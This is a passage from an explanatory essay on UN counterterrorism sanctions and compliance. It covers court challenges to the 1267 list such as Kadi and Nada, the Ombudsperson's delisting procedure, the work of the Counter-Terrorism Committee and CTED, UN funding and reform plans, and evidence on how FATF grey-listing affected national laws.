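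Al-Ajmi came off the list because the state that had proposed listing him asked for his removal, according to the committee's notice in Mr. Sanctions' *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions* (2026). Sanctions end sixty days after such a request unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep them or one member refers the case to the full Council. His ended on 24 October 2026. That was a Saturday, which suggests that the sixty days simply ran out. Removal from the 1267 list does not cancel a national designation, so a delisted person's assets may still be frozen in some countries.

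### The Kadi judgments

Courts had less difficulty with designations that governments chose themselves. In December 2006 an EU court annulled the freeze on the People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exile opposition group, because the EU had not told the group why it was on the resolution 1373 list. The Security Council had not named the group, so the court could require the EU to give reasons without putting any state in breach of the UN Charter.

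The United States suspected Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with investments in Europe, of passing money to Al-Qaida through a charity, the Muwafaq Foundation. The committee listed him on 17 October 2001, and the EU froze his assets two days later. He denied the allegation, and no court convicted him of it. Nobody showed him the evidence, and the UN had no office where he could complain. At that time a listed person could only ask his own government, or that of the country where he lived, to take up his case with the committee.

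No court can hear a private person's claim against the Security Council, so Kadi sued the EU over the regulation that froze his assets. In 2005 the EU's lower court ruled against him. It reasoned that states' duties under the Charter prevail over EU law, and that the EU had merely copied the Council's decision, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing that decision. The court made an exception for the few rules of international law that no authority may override, such as the ban on torture, but found that the EU had not broken any of them.

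The EU Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It held that every EU regulation must respect the fundamental rights protected by EU law, even one that carries out an order from the Security Council. The court said it was reviewing only the regulation, and that a judgment against the regulation would not challenge the resolution's authority in international law. It accepted that the EU could freeze Kadi's assets without warning, since otherwise he could move them first. But the EU had neither told him the reasons afterwards nor let him reply. The court found that this violated his rights to defend himself and to go to court. It found that the EU had also violated his right to property, because he had had no chance to put his case.

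The court left the freeze on Kadi's assets in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the committee, sent it to Kadi, read his comments and renewed the freeze in November 2008.

He sued again, this time over the evidence. The lower court ruled for him in 2010, and the Commission, the Council of the EU (which represents the member governments) and Britain appealed. The Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 18 July 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for a listing is specific enough for the person to answer and has a solid basis in fact. The burden of proof is on the EU, not the listed person. If the EU cannot get the evidence from the committee, the judges decide without it. They can look at secret material, but the EU cannot cite secrecy in place of evidence.

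The summary failed this test. The court found that one allegation, about companies in Albania said to have passed money to extremists, was too vague for Kadi to answer. The others were specific, but the EU had no evidence for them. Kadi admitted, for example, that in 1992 he had hired the man who ran the foundation's European offices. He said he did so to help refugees from the war in Bosnia, and the EU could produce no evidence to contradict him.

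By then the judgment made little practical difference to him, because the committee had removed him from the list on 5 October 2012 and the EU had unfrozen his assets soon afterwards. The United States kept its own designation until 2014.

Many international lawyers disliked the 2008 judgment. Duties under the UN Charter prevail over those under other treaties, including the EU's founding treaties. If the EU had released Kadi's money while he was still on the list, its member states would have had to break either EU law or the Charter, even though the court had left the resolution untouched. Sanctions also work badly if each region applies its own standard, because people can move money to wherever the courts are most lenient.

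These drawbacks are real, but letting the lower court's 2005 ruling stand would have been worse. Any government able to persuade the committee could have had a person's assets frozen across Europe indefinitely, without having to show a judge any evidence. The clash that the critics feared never quite happened, because the EU kept Kadi's assets frozen for as long as he was on the UN list.

### London and Strasbourg

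Britain's Supreme Court dealt with both kinds of list in a single judgment, *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, in January 2010. Ministers had made orders freezing people's assets under a 1946 statute that lets the government carry out Council decisions without a vote in Parliament. One order, for national designations, allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The judges pointed out that clause 1(c) of Resolution 1373 covers people who commit or facilitate terrorist acts and does not mention suspects. The government had gone further than the Council required, and it needed Parliament's approval for that. The judges struck down the whole order, and Parliament passed an emergency act within two weeks.

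Hani Youssef was among those who challenged a second order, which applied the 1267 list. Although the government had done only what the Council told it to, the judges struck down the part of the order that froze listed people's assets, because it gave them no effective way to challenge their listing in court. In their view, a general power to carry out Council decisions did not allow the government to take away such a basic right. Like the EU court, they avoided ruling on the resolution itself. But they relied on the limits of ministers' powers, so Parliament could solve the problem by passing a clearer law. An ordinary EU regulation could not resolve the EU court's objection in the same way, because it cannot override fundamental rights.

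The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Its first major case on the 1267 list, *Nada v. Switzerland*, concerned the travel ban. Youssef Nada, an Egyptian-born businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian town of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. The committee listed him in November 2001. The ban allowed Italy to admit him because he was an Italian citizen, but he could reach the rest of Italy only through Switzerland, and the Swiss authorities would not let him cross. He was more or less confined to the town for about six years, unable to visit his doctors or attend family events elsewhere.

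Swiss prosecutors had investigated him and closed the case in 2005 without finding enough evidence to charge him. Switzerland's highest court was sympathetic but decided it could not overrule the Council. The committee removed him from the list in September 2009.

In September 2012 the Strasbourg court ruled that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. It found that Switzerland had more freedom than it claimed, without deciding whether the Charter or the Convention prevails. The Swiss government could have supported his removal much sooner, or asked for exemptions suited to an elderly man living in an enclave. It did not tell the committee until September 2009 that the investigation had ended four years earlier. The committee removed him from the list three weeks later.

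This cautious approach worked because Switzerland had left so much undone. It is less help to a government that has done everything it can and still faces an order from the Council. The court had to go further in 2016, in *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland*, which concerned a man whom another UN committee had listed as a financier for Saddam Hussein's secret services. Switzerland planned to confiscate his assets, as the Council required, and Swiss judges had checked only that his name was on the list. The Strasbourg court held that unless a resolution expressly forbids it, judges must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary. Switzerland should at least have given him a real chance to show that his listing was arbitrary. That standard is much weaker than the one in the second *Kadi* judgment, which requires proof from the authorities.

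None of these courts could remove anyone from the UN's list, which only the Security Council could change. A man who won his case in the EU courts in Luxembourg could still have his assets frozen in Singapore or Jeddah.

### The Ombudsperson

The Council first responded to its critics in 2006 by creating the Focal Point, an office in the UN secretariat that received removal requests and passed them to governments. Listed people no longer needed a government to sponsor them, but the Focal Point could not investigate, and a single member of the committee could still block a removal. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first *Kadi* judgment, the Council created the Ombudsperson in resolution 1904. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010.

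A person who wants to be removed from the list writes to the Ombudsperson, who spends about four months collecting information from governments, the Monitoring Team and other sources. The Ombudsperson then spends about two months discussing the case with the petitioner, usually in an interview, and gives him a chance to answer the allegations. Either stage can take longer if necessary. Afterward, the Ombudsperson sends the committee a report with a recommendation.

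The Council had not set a standard of proof, so Prost had to choose one. She asked whether there was enough information for a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This is well below the criminal standard, as one would expect for a preventive measure. She applied it to the situation at the time of the petition, not when the petitioner was first listed. A man who raised money for Al-Qaida in 2001 can therefore come off the list by showing that he has since broken with it.

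At first the committee could ignore the Ombudsperson's recommendations. In its second Kadi ruling, in 2010, the EU's lower court said that the new office was no substitute for a judge because removal still required every member's consent. Nine months later, in resolution 1989 of June 2011, the Council reversed the rule. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions now end after sixty days unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A member that opposes removal can refer the case to the full Council for a vote, where the permanent members have a veto. In the first ten years, no member did so, and the committee did not overturn any of the Ombudsperson's recommendations.

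Kadi was removed from the list in 2012 through this procedure. Given the dates, it seems unlikely that the Council would have created the Ombudsperson, or strengthened the office so quickly, without pressure from the courts, though several governments had also been asking for reform.

Most petitions succeed. By the time of a 2021 Ombudsperson's report, the committee had decided 88 cases through the full procedure, granting 65 and refusing 23, a success rate of 74 per cent (United Nations, 2021). The successful petitions led to the removal of 60 people and 28 groups. By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions in all (United Nations, 2024), 18 more than the 93 cases of all kinds resolved by the 2021 report. The 2021 figures don't include the outcomes of those 18. Even if all 18 had failed, the success rate would still have been 61 per cent.

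The figures suggest that the committee listed or kept many people without enough reason, particularly those it added in a hurry after September 2001. They don't show that three-quarters of the names on the list should be removed, because people with good cases are more likely to petition, while the leaders of Islamic State presumably don't bother. Some successful petitioners had also changed their ways. Almost none of the 65 would have come off the list so soon under the old rule if even one government had wanted to keep them on.

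### What the Ombudsperson cannot do

Governments hold most of the evidence, and none has to share it. Some have agreed to show the Ombudsperson classified material, but others send only what they choose. Governments can also obstruct an investigation. In a case described in the 2021 report, the authorities in one country said if the Ombudsperson travelled there, they would prevent him from meeting the petitioner, so he had to conduct the interview by video.

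The petitioner never sees the Ombudsperson's full report. He gets a summary of the reasons for the decision, and governments can have sensitive material removed from it. He cannot appeal a refusal, though he can petition again if he has new information. If he is removed from the list, he gets no compensation for the years when he couldn't use his money. For these reasons, the EU Court of Justice said in 2013 that the reforms still did not provide effective judicial protection, and it continued to demand evidence from the EU.

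The Ombudsperson's post was vacant for almost a year between 2017 and 2018, and nobody could send the committee a recommendation during that time. The office is also not permanent, and the Council renews its mandate for a few years at a time. The latest extension runs to June 2027, and the Council plans to review the mandate by 17 May of that year, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024). The resolution extending the mandate forbids the Ombudsperson to take instructions from any government. Judges have the same independence, but the body whose decisions they review does not usually decide whether their court stays open.

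The most serious limit is that the Ombudsperson covers only the 1267 list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists, such as those for North Korea, Libya and the Taliban, must apply to the Focal Point, according to a United Nations budget report. The Taliban lost access to the Ombudsperson when the Council moved them to their own list in 2011. An Al-Qaida financier whom the committee listed in early 2001 can now apply to the Ombudsperson, but a Taliban official listed on the same day under the same resolution cannot.

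In July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2744, which strengthened the Focal Point. The Secretary-General now appoints the office-holder in consultation with a new working group of Council members, and the sanctions committees have to revise their guidelines (United Nations, 2024). But the Council did not extend the rule that makes the Ombudsperson's recommendations effective, so one government can still prevent a removal from the lists the Focal Point handles. This is probably because the pressure from the courts had been on the 1267 list. Most of the successful cases came from people tied to Al-Qaida, and few listed North Korean officials are likely to sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg.

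### Syria's president comes off the list

The Council can also remove a name by resolution, without involving the Ombudsperson. It did this for Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had led the Al-Nusrah Front under the name Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani. The committee listed him in 2013. Al-Nusrah broke publicly with Al-Qaida in 2016 and merged the next year into a new group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which the committee treated as the same organisation. In December 2024 HTS led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, and al-Sharaa became Syria's head of state while still on the list.

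He then needed the committee's permission to travel abroad. The Monitoring Team's report on the second half of 2025 records six exemption requests on his behalf, all of which the committee granted.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2799 (2025)* (2025) removed al-Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, from the list on 6 November 2025. Fourteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The United States had written the draft, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). Al-Sharaa visited the White House four days after the vote. China's delegate complained that the United States had pushed the text through to serve its own interests, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025)* (2025). He said that foreign fighters in Syria, including Uighur militants of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, were still a danger.

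China could have blocked a removal in the committee by objecting. The United States took the question to the full Council, which forced China to choose between a public veto and an abstention. Unlike a petitioner to the Ombudsperson, al-Sharaa did not have to show that the case against him was weak. Supporters of the resolution talked mainly about Syria's recovery, its political transition, and the new government's promises to fight terrorism.

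HTS took longer. China at first objected to removing it, according to Massoud (2026) in *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list*. Maya Ungar, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Massoud that the dispute gave Beijing leverage over Syria's policy towards the Uighur fighters. The group was removed on 27 February 2026. Massoud describes a vote in the Security Council, but according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, the sanctions committee made the decision, so China must have dropped its objection. The removal notice reprinted the group's old entry, including the statement that it "remains aligned with Al-Qaida". Eight months later the committee removed al-Ajmi and two former Al-Nusrah commanders, all of whom it had listed for their ties to the delisted group.

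## The Counter-Terrorism Committee: monitoring states and helping them comply

Resolution 1373 sets no penalty for disobeying its orders, and the Counter-Terrorism Committee cannot fine or sanction a state. The committee's fifteen members decide by consensus, so any one of them, permanent or elected, can block a decision. The committee can report a persistent offender to the full Security Council, which declared in 2001 that it would "take all necessary steps" to see the resolution carried out. However, the Council has never punished a state for failing to comply.

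The first chair, British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, assured governments that the committee would not behave like a tribunal. He needed them to describe the gaps in their own laws, and few would have done so for a body collecting evidence against them. The chair has since usually gone to an elected member of the Council, and how active the committee is depends a good deal on who holds the post. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who has worked for the committee's staff and represented Britain on it, writes in The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* that Egypt and Peru were active chairs between 2016 and 2019, and that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine seem to have slowed the committee since.

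### Reports and written questions

Many governments missed the 90-day deadline for their first report, but by mid-2003 all 191 UN members had sent one, including Switzerland and East Timor, which had joined since the resolution. Few UN reporting systems have ever received reports from every member.

The committee hired about ten outside experts, who compared each state's report with the resolution clause by clause and drafted a letter of questions. A typical question was which article of the penal code covered raising money at home for an attack abroad. The state had about three months to reply, and the committee usually followed up with another letter. It asked about laws first, then about the police, customs and financial agencies that had to enforce them, and finally about cooperation with other countries.

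By 2006 this correspondence had produced around 600 reports and exhausted many governments. A small country might have one or two officials able to write such a report, and they also had to answer the 1267 committee and, from 2004, another committee on weapons of mass destruction. By late 2003 dozens of states had missed a deadline. The later questions were also harder to settle by letter. A government could prove that it had made terrorist financing an offence by sending a copy of the statute, but the committee could not verify from a letter that border guards were checking passports properly.

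In January 2004 the committee's chair, the Spanish ambassador Inocencio Arias, told the Council that states were struggling with the resolution and that the committee was badly equipped to help them. In February his colleagues proposed a permanent staff. On 26 March the Council adopted resolution 1535, which created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, or CTED. The Madrid commuter train bombings, which had killed more than 190 people fifteen days earlier, probably sped up the vote, although the plan predated them.

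### The Executive Directorate

CTED is a special political mission, a label the UN mostly uses for envoys and for offices in countries at war. It is based at UN headquarters in New York, and the committee sets its policy. It has roughly 40 staff, many of them lawyers or former police, customs and finance officials, and costs about $10 million a year. The UN's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute, covers this cost, so CTED doesn't have to raise its own funds.

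CTED is a special political mission, so it closes unless the Council renews its mandate. The latest renewal, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2810 (2025)* (2025), lists seven earlier resolutions on the directorate in its preamble. The United States wrote the draft, which left CTED's tasks unchanged. According to Security Council Report, the only real dispute was over the length of the mandate. The United States wanted it to end on 31 March 2028, while the other fourteen members wanted the usual four years. The United States proposed its date under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline, and thirteen members objected. The compromise end date was 5 January 2029, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 29 December 2025.

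The resolution's text, which governs, renews CTED's mandate for three years and a few days. The United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025), the web page for the recording of the meeting, correctly gives January 2029 in its summary, but its headline mistakenly describes the renewal as "for one year".

### How a country visit works

CTED took over much of the report writing from states. It now drafts its own survey of each state's laws and agencies, using information from the government, international organisations and public sources, and shares it with that government. CTED also visits states, and its first team went to Morocco in 2005.

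The committee picks the countries each year, and CTED asks each government for its consent through its mission in New York. A government can refuse, but if it agrees, CTED invites specialists from other bodies, such as Interpol, the World Customs Organization and the UN's civil aviation agency, who are better qualified than lawyers to assess airports and customs posts. In Belgium the experts discussed the terrorist threat, trials, local monitoring of radicalised people and border checks, met civil society groups, and inspected Brussels airport and a cargo terminal. The Belgian Foreign Ministry announced the visit under the title *UN gives positive assessment of Belgium’s progress in preventing and combating terrorism*, which suggests that governments use these visits to publicise favourable assessments.

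Under the UN timetable, CTED gives the committee its preliminary findings within two weeks of a visit, with the visited state present. At that stage it can also refer requests for training or equipment to other agencies. Within 45 days of the visit, it sends the state a full draft report. The state has 30 days to comment, and CTED has another 15 to consider the comments and pass the report to the committee, which may amend it before adopting it. Nine months after receiving the final version, the state should report what it has done about the recommendations. The committee may also ask for an oral briefing within fifteen months.

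Under the timetable, the committee receives the report about three months after the visit, but according to The Global Observatory, CTED sometimes finishes its reports long after that or not at all. Because the committee works by consensus, members friendly to the visited state can also try to soften the wording. CTED visited Somalia in 2025, when Somalia was on the Council and therefore on the committee that considers the report.

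By September 2024 CTED had made 205 visits to 119 states, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments*. It had never visited the other 74 UN members, and the published figures do not show how many of them had refused. Few recent visits have been to new countries. An earlier CTED count gave 181 visits to 117 states, so the next 24 visits added only two. Return visits let CTED check whether a state acted on its advice, but they can take years to happen. CTED first visited Armenia in September 2007 and returned more than ten years later, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee.

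In 2025 CTED visited seven states: Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia. Its director, Natalia Gherman, gave the list to the Council in February 2026 (United Nations, *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*, 2026). At seven visits a year, CTED would need more than 27 years to visit every UN member once. Terrorists kill far more people in Somalia and Chad than in Malta and Norway, but every state has the same obligations, and a rich country with good agencies can be asked to help others. When CTED visited Denmark in 2018, one of its aims was to find areas in which Denmark could help other states.

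### What outsiders can read

Anyone can read the national reports from 2001 to 2006 on the committee's website. The committee decided not to publish later ones. It also used to publish global surveys, which described progress region by region, but the Council discontinued them in 2021.

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| National reports, 2001–2006 | Anyone |
| Later national reports | The committee and CTED |
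| CTED's survey of a state's laws | CTED and that state |
| Visit reports | The committee, the visited state and, unless that state objects, UN counterterrorism agencies |
| Global surveys, up to 2021 | Anyone |

Governments may publish the reports on visits to their countries. Finland has done so, and several others release theirs on request, but most reports are not public. Until a few years ago, even the UN agencies that were supposed to act on the findings could not see many of the reports. CTED has placed 52 visit reports, equal to about a quarter of the number of visits, on a shared platform that opened in March 2020.

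Defenders of secrecy usually argue that governments will not admit experts, or speak frankly to them, if the results will be public. This argument has some merit, since CTED depends on governments' consent. But the Financial Action Task Force publishes its evaluations of much the same laws, and governments still admit its assessors, though they have a stronger reason to do so because a bad evaluation can cost them money.

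### Who pays for the help

Many states that fall short want to comply but lack the lawyers, computers or money. CTED can identify what they need, but it has no funds of its own for capacity-building (training, legal drafting and equipment), so it has to persuade others to provide it. The Council has called on UN agencies and donors to use CTED's assessments when they design projects (CTED factsheet, 2021), but they don't have to.

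The largest UN provider is the Office of Counter-Terrorism, which the General Assembly created in 2017. It serves the Assembly's 2006 counterterrorism strategy, which has capacity-building as one of its four pillars, according to the office's *United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. The office took over a training centre that Saudi Arabia had paid the UN to set up in 2011 and had given another $100 million in 2014. Qatar became the other main backer when it pledged $75 million in 2018.

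*Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Global Center on Cooperative Security, a Washington research group, puts total contributions to the office at $402 million by May 2025. The office received $65.9 million from its trust fund in 2025, and its share of the UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $10.2 million. Donors therefore provide roughly six dollars for every one that member states pay through their dues, and they usually specify what the money is for. By September 2025 the office had about 200 staff, nearly half of them outside New York, in places such as Doha, Nairobi and Budapest.

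The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), based in Vienna, has had a terrorism branch for longer. It drafts laws and trains prosecutors and investigators, also mostly with donors' money. Governments also help one another directly. The State Department's Antiterrorism Assistance programme, which has trained foreign police since the 1980s, received well over $100 million a year from Congress in the late 2010s, more than the UN office now gets from all its donors.

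The money helps states collect data on air passengers, for example, as the Council requires. In the UN's Countering Terrorist Travel Programme, the Office of Counter-Terrorism deals with ministers, UNODC drafts the law and trains officials, the civil aviation agency advises on standards, and the UN's technology office supplies software that the Netherlands donated. CTED also takes part. A poor country could hardly assemble all this by itself, and a commercial system would be expensive.

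### Kyrgyzstan, 2012 to 2016

The committee visited Kyrgyzstan in April 2012. Its recommendations are confidential, but the main gaps were already public, because the Financial Action Task Force had named the country six months earlier for weak laws on terrorist financing and on freezing assets. UNODC, which works in the capital, Bishkek, offered help with such laws. It is difficult for an outsider to establish how much of that help Kyrgyzstan used, or whether the committee's findings influenced its decision.

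Kyrgyzstan did change its laws, and the task force took it off the list in June 2014. CTED returned for three days in February 2016 to discuss the country's progress on legal matters, terrorist financing, policing and border management. Kyrgyz officials described what they had done since the first visit, including "important legislative amendments", according to the Eurasian Group's *CTED undertakes follow-up assessment visit to Kyrgyzstan* (2016). (The Eurasian Group is a regional counterpart of the task force.)

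The committee found a country with weak laws and came back to find better ones, an apparent success. But the committee may not have caused the improvement, because the government was under financial pressure over the same laws at the same time. The reports of progress also came from the officials responsible for it, and new statutes don't show that prosecutors use them well.

### Duplication, donors and weak evaluation

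Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues count 46 UN bodies and other international organisations involved in the UN's counterterrorism work. Work overlaps even within the Office of Counter-Terrorism, where the UN's internal auditors reported in 2025 that all five main units, including the one responsible for coordination, were running capacity-building projects. The office also competes with UNODC for work with police and courts. Even the passenger data programme, which the UN presents as a model of cooperation, has so many partners that some people interviewed for the review could not tell which partner would be accountable for a failure.

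Their more serious complaint is that an office that depends on earmarked grants has to offer projects donors will pay for, and donors like short projects with visible results. The states with the worst gaps may want longer, less visible work, such as years of support for a court system. Outsiders also found it hard to track the office's funding until March 2026, when it opened a public dashboard.

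Nobody can say with much confidence what this work has achieved. Evaluations of UNODC's terrorism branch record what it delivered but not what changed as a result, according to Just Security's *Time for Rightsizing* (2025). An evaluator can easily count the judges who attended a course, but would have to return two years later to see whether they ran trials differently. Just Security's *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the Office of Counter-Terrorism, whose regular budget has grown nearly seven-fold since 2017 without evidence of results. In 2021 the Council asked CTED to review how effective and timely its visits and recommendations were, but by late 2025 the wider UN membership had not seen the review.

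Governments that have received visits view them more favourably. Representatives of Turkmenistan, Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon, and a retired Malaysian police officer, described the benefits in October 2025, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *The Counter-Terrorism Committee commemorates 20 years of CTED* (2025). They were speaking at an anniversary event, so this is weak evidence. Fink's defence in The Global Observatory is more persuasive because it is more specific. A visit forces ministries that rarely talk to each other to agree on answers to CTED's questions. Voluntary reports back to the committee from states such as the Philippines, South Africa and the Maldives have also made the effects of CTED's advice easier to see, although the states choose which recommendations to mention.

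The committee could easily test the defence by publishing each recommendation next to the state's nine-month reply. Recommendations about weaknesses that terrorists could exploit would have to stay secret, but pointing out a missing clause in a penal code would not help anyone carry out an attack.

### Plans to merge and cut

The UN ran short of money in 2025, largely because of late and unpaid dues and the prospect of American cuts. Secretary-General António Guterres began a reorganisation called UN80, named for the organisation's eightieth anniversary. An internal paper that leaked that spring suggested a single counterterrorism office, and Guterres then spoke of consolidating the UN's counterterrorism activities within the Office of Counter-Terrorism. Turkey and Kuwait reportedly offered to host some of the staff.

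A merger would reduce the duplication, but Just Security argued that it could destroy what works. UNODC's branch has criminal justice lawyers who might not last in an office with a very different culture. CTED would be even harder to absorb because it works for the Security Council and holds confidential reports, while the Office of Counter-Terrorism works for the Secretary-General and depends on donors. An office that asked Qatar for money and also assessed Qatar's laws would have a conflict of interest.

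The plans had shrunk by September 2025, when Guterres was proposing less than a full merger: UNODC's branch would report to the head of the Office of Counter-Terrorism. In December the Council renewed CTED as a separate body. Member states have the final say on changes to the UN's structure, as UN Geneva (2026) noted in May.

The cuts went further than the mergers. The UN Secretariat lost 21 per cent of its posts for 2026. The Office of Counter-Terrorism lost 15.5 per cent of its regular budget and twelve posts, and six more posts were moved to Budapest and Madrid. The cuts do not affect donors' grants, so the office now depends more on donors.

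In mid-2026 the General Assembly reviewed its counter-terrorism strategy and left the text almost unchanged. It did not add the tighter rules on reporting results that some states had wanted. Just Security urged governments to demand evidence of results from the office before the next review, which is due in 2029, the year CTED's mandate ends.

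## Whether states complied and whether it reduced terrorism

Strong evidence shows that states changed their laws after 2001, but their record of applying those laws is much weaker. Nobody has shown convincingly that the laws reduced terrorism, and a government can enforce a law against terrorist financing without preventing any attacks.

### New laws, after a long delay

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism, the political scientist Julia Morse said in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Nearly every country has such a law today. The Financing Convention had four parties at the time of the attacks and 188 by late 2018. Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws by 2012.

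These totals don't show how long governments took to pass strong laws. Many of the laws passed straight after the attacks had large gaps, and in 2009 only about 20 countries had what Morse regards as strong laws on terrorist financing. By 2015 more than 100 did. Most of this change began only after the Council's binding order, backed by the Counter-Terrorism Committee's letters and visits, had been in force for eight years.

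The count is a little unfair to the Council, because a strong law here means roughly one that meets the standard of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Until 2019, the FATF called for a wider financing offence than the Council did, so a state could have done everything resolution 1373 demanded and still not be among the 20. But if the resolution had been enough on its own, there would be no obvious reason for the number to jump after 2010.

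### How FATF's lists work

FATF began publishing a new list of countries with weak laws in February 2010. The G7 had set up FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has about 40 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, although it suspended Russia in 2023. Most other countries have committed to following its non-binding recommendations through nine regional bodies.

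In October 2001, a month after the Council adopted resolution 1373, FATF added special recommendations on terrorist financing. In the first, it told states to join the Financing Convention and carry out the UN's resolutions on the subject, including 1373. FATF's standards still require states to criminalise terrorist financing and to have a system for freezing assets under both the 1267 list and resolution 1373.

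Roughly every ten years, a team of officials from other governments and international organisations reads a country's laws, visits, and rates it on each of FATF's 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. Since 2013 evaluators have also rated how well the country's system works in practice, including whether it prosecutes people who finance terrorism. FATF's members discuss the draft report before they publish it. A country with enough bad ratings gets some time to improve, and if it makes too little progress, FATF can list it.

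Countries on FATF's grey list have promised to work with it on their weaknesses, while those on its black list have done too little and are not cooperating, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank. FATF has asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. Many more countries have been on the grey list. By June 2025, FATF had listed 87 countries at one time or another, according to *Greylisted and Red Flags*, an article by the terrorist-financing researcher Jessica Davis for Insight Threat Intelligence.

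FATF's grey list carries no sanctions, but Morse argues that it works through banks. Regulators require banks to identify their customers and scrutinize the risky ones, and they fine banks that fail to. The British bank Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and breaches of sanctions. But the rules don't define exactly which customers are risky, so banks rely heavily on the customer's country, and the grey list is easy to include in a risk model. Banks may then delay payments to and from a listed country, charge more for them, or stop doing business there.

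Local banks lose money when this happens, so they ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks fell sharply after FATF threatened to move the country to a harsher category. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos abroad, and the remittance companies lobbied for new laws. Turkey, a FATF member, resisted longer, and FATF had to threaten to suspend its membership as well.

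### What listing adds to the resolution

Morse compared how quickly countries listed by FATF and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. In 2009 none of the countries that FATF later listed had such a law, compared with about a fifth of those it never listed. But nearly all the listed countries had one within 60 months, while an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of adopting one in that time. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer than some listed countries.

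She estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt a strong law. Presumably she is comparing the rates at which countries acted, because an increase from 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent is only fourfold. At eight times the rate, a 25 per cent chance over five years becomes about 90 per cent, which fits her other figures.

This is good evidence that listing had an effect beyond that of resolution 1373, which bound listed and unlisted countries alike and so cannot explain the difference between them. But because the resolution bound every country, the comparison cannot measure what it contributed. The list might also have met more resistance without the resolution, though nobody has tested this. Most listed countries had no seat in FATF and could have complained that a club of rich states was dictating their criminal law, but the Security Council had already ordered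 them to pass many of the same laws.

FATF also selects countries because their laws are weak, agrees a plan of changes with each, and takes them off the list once they have made the changes. Foreign experts often help draft the laws, as the UN offered to do for Kyrgyzstan. Morse's estimate therefore combines the effects of a deadline, a plan, outside help and the fear of losing business, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

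It's less clear that listed countries lose much money. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, reported that international banks moved resources away from listed states, and her estimate implies a fall of about 14 per cent in cross-border bank lending. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question this finding. Morse's statistical model dropped every country with missing data on any control variable, which left only ten. With all 47 listed countries and 88 unlisted ones in the sample, they estimate a fall of about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no consistent harm to portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

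One likely reason is that banks have better information than the list gives them. They buy profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, and regulators expect them to check many other official lists, which often conflict. A bank that already knows a lot about an exporter in Manila learns little more from FATF's opinion of the Philippines.

If that is right, many governments changed their laws for fear of a punishment that was usually mild. The list could still have worked, because finance ministers respond to the losses they expect. But such a threat depends on reputation and may weaken as governments notice how little other countries lost.

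An average close to zero can also hide serious harm to a few places. Morse says that for a time no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, although tighter capital rules also contributed to this. In *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, Morse (2020) also associates international financial cooperation with lower exports, because banks in weaker economies have less credit to offer traders. Poor countries bear most of the burden of listing. In June 2025 the lists included twelve African countries and only three places that Davis counts as Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands.

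### Laws that few prosecutors use

FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) found that 69 per cent of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. That is about 134 jurisdictions, based on the total of 194 given by the law firm White & Case in *The evolving threat of terrorist financing*. CTED and France led the work on the FATF report, according to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board in *FATF Releases Major Update on Terrorist Financing Risks*.

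Countries do far better when evaluators look only at their laws and institutions. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations in place, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the duty to criminalise money laundering, a related crime. But field experiments show that banks often fail to screen their customers as the law requires, and banks in rich countries are among the worst offenders.

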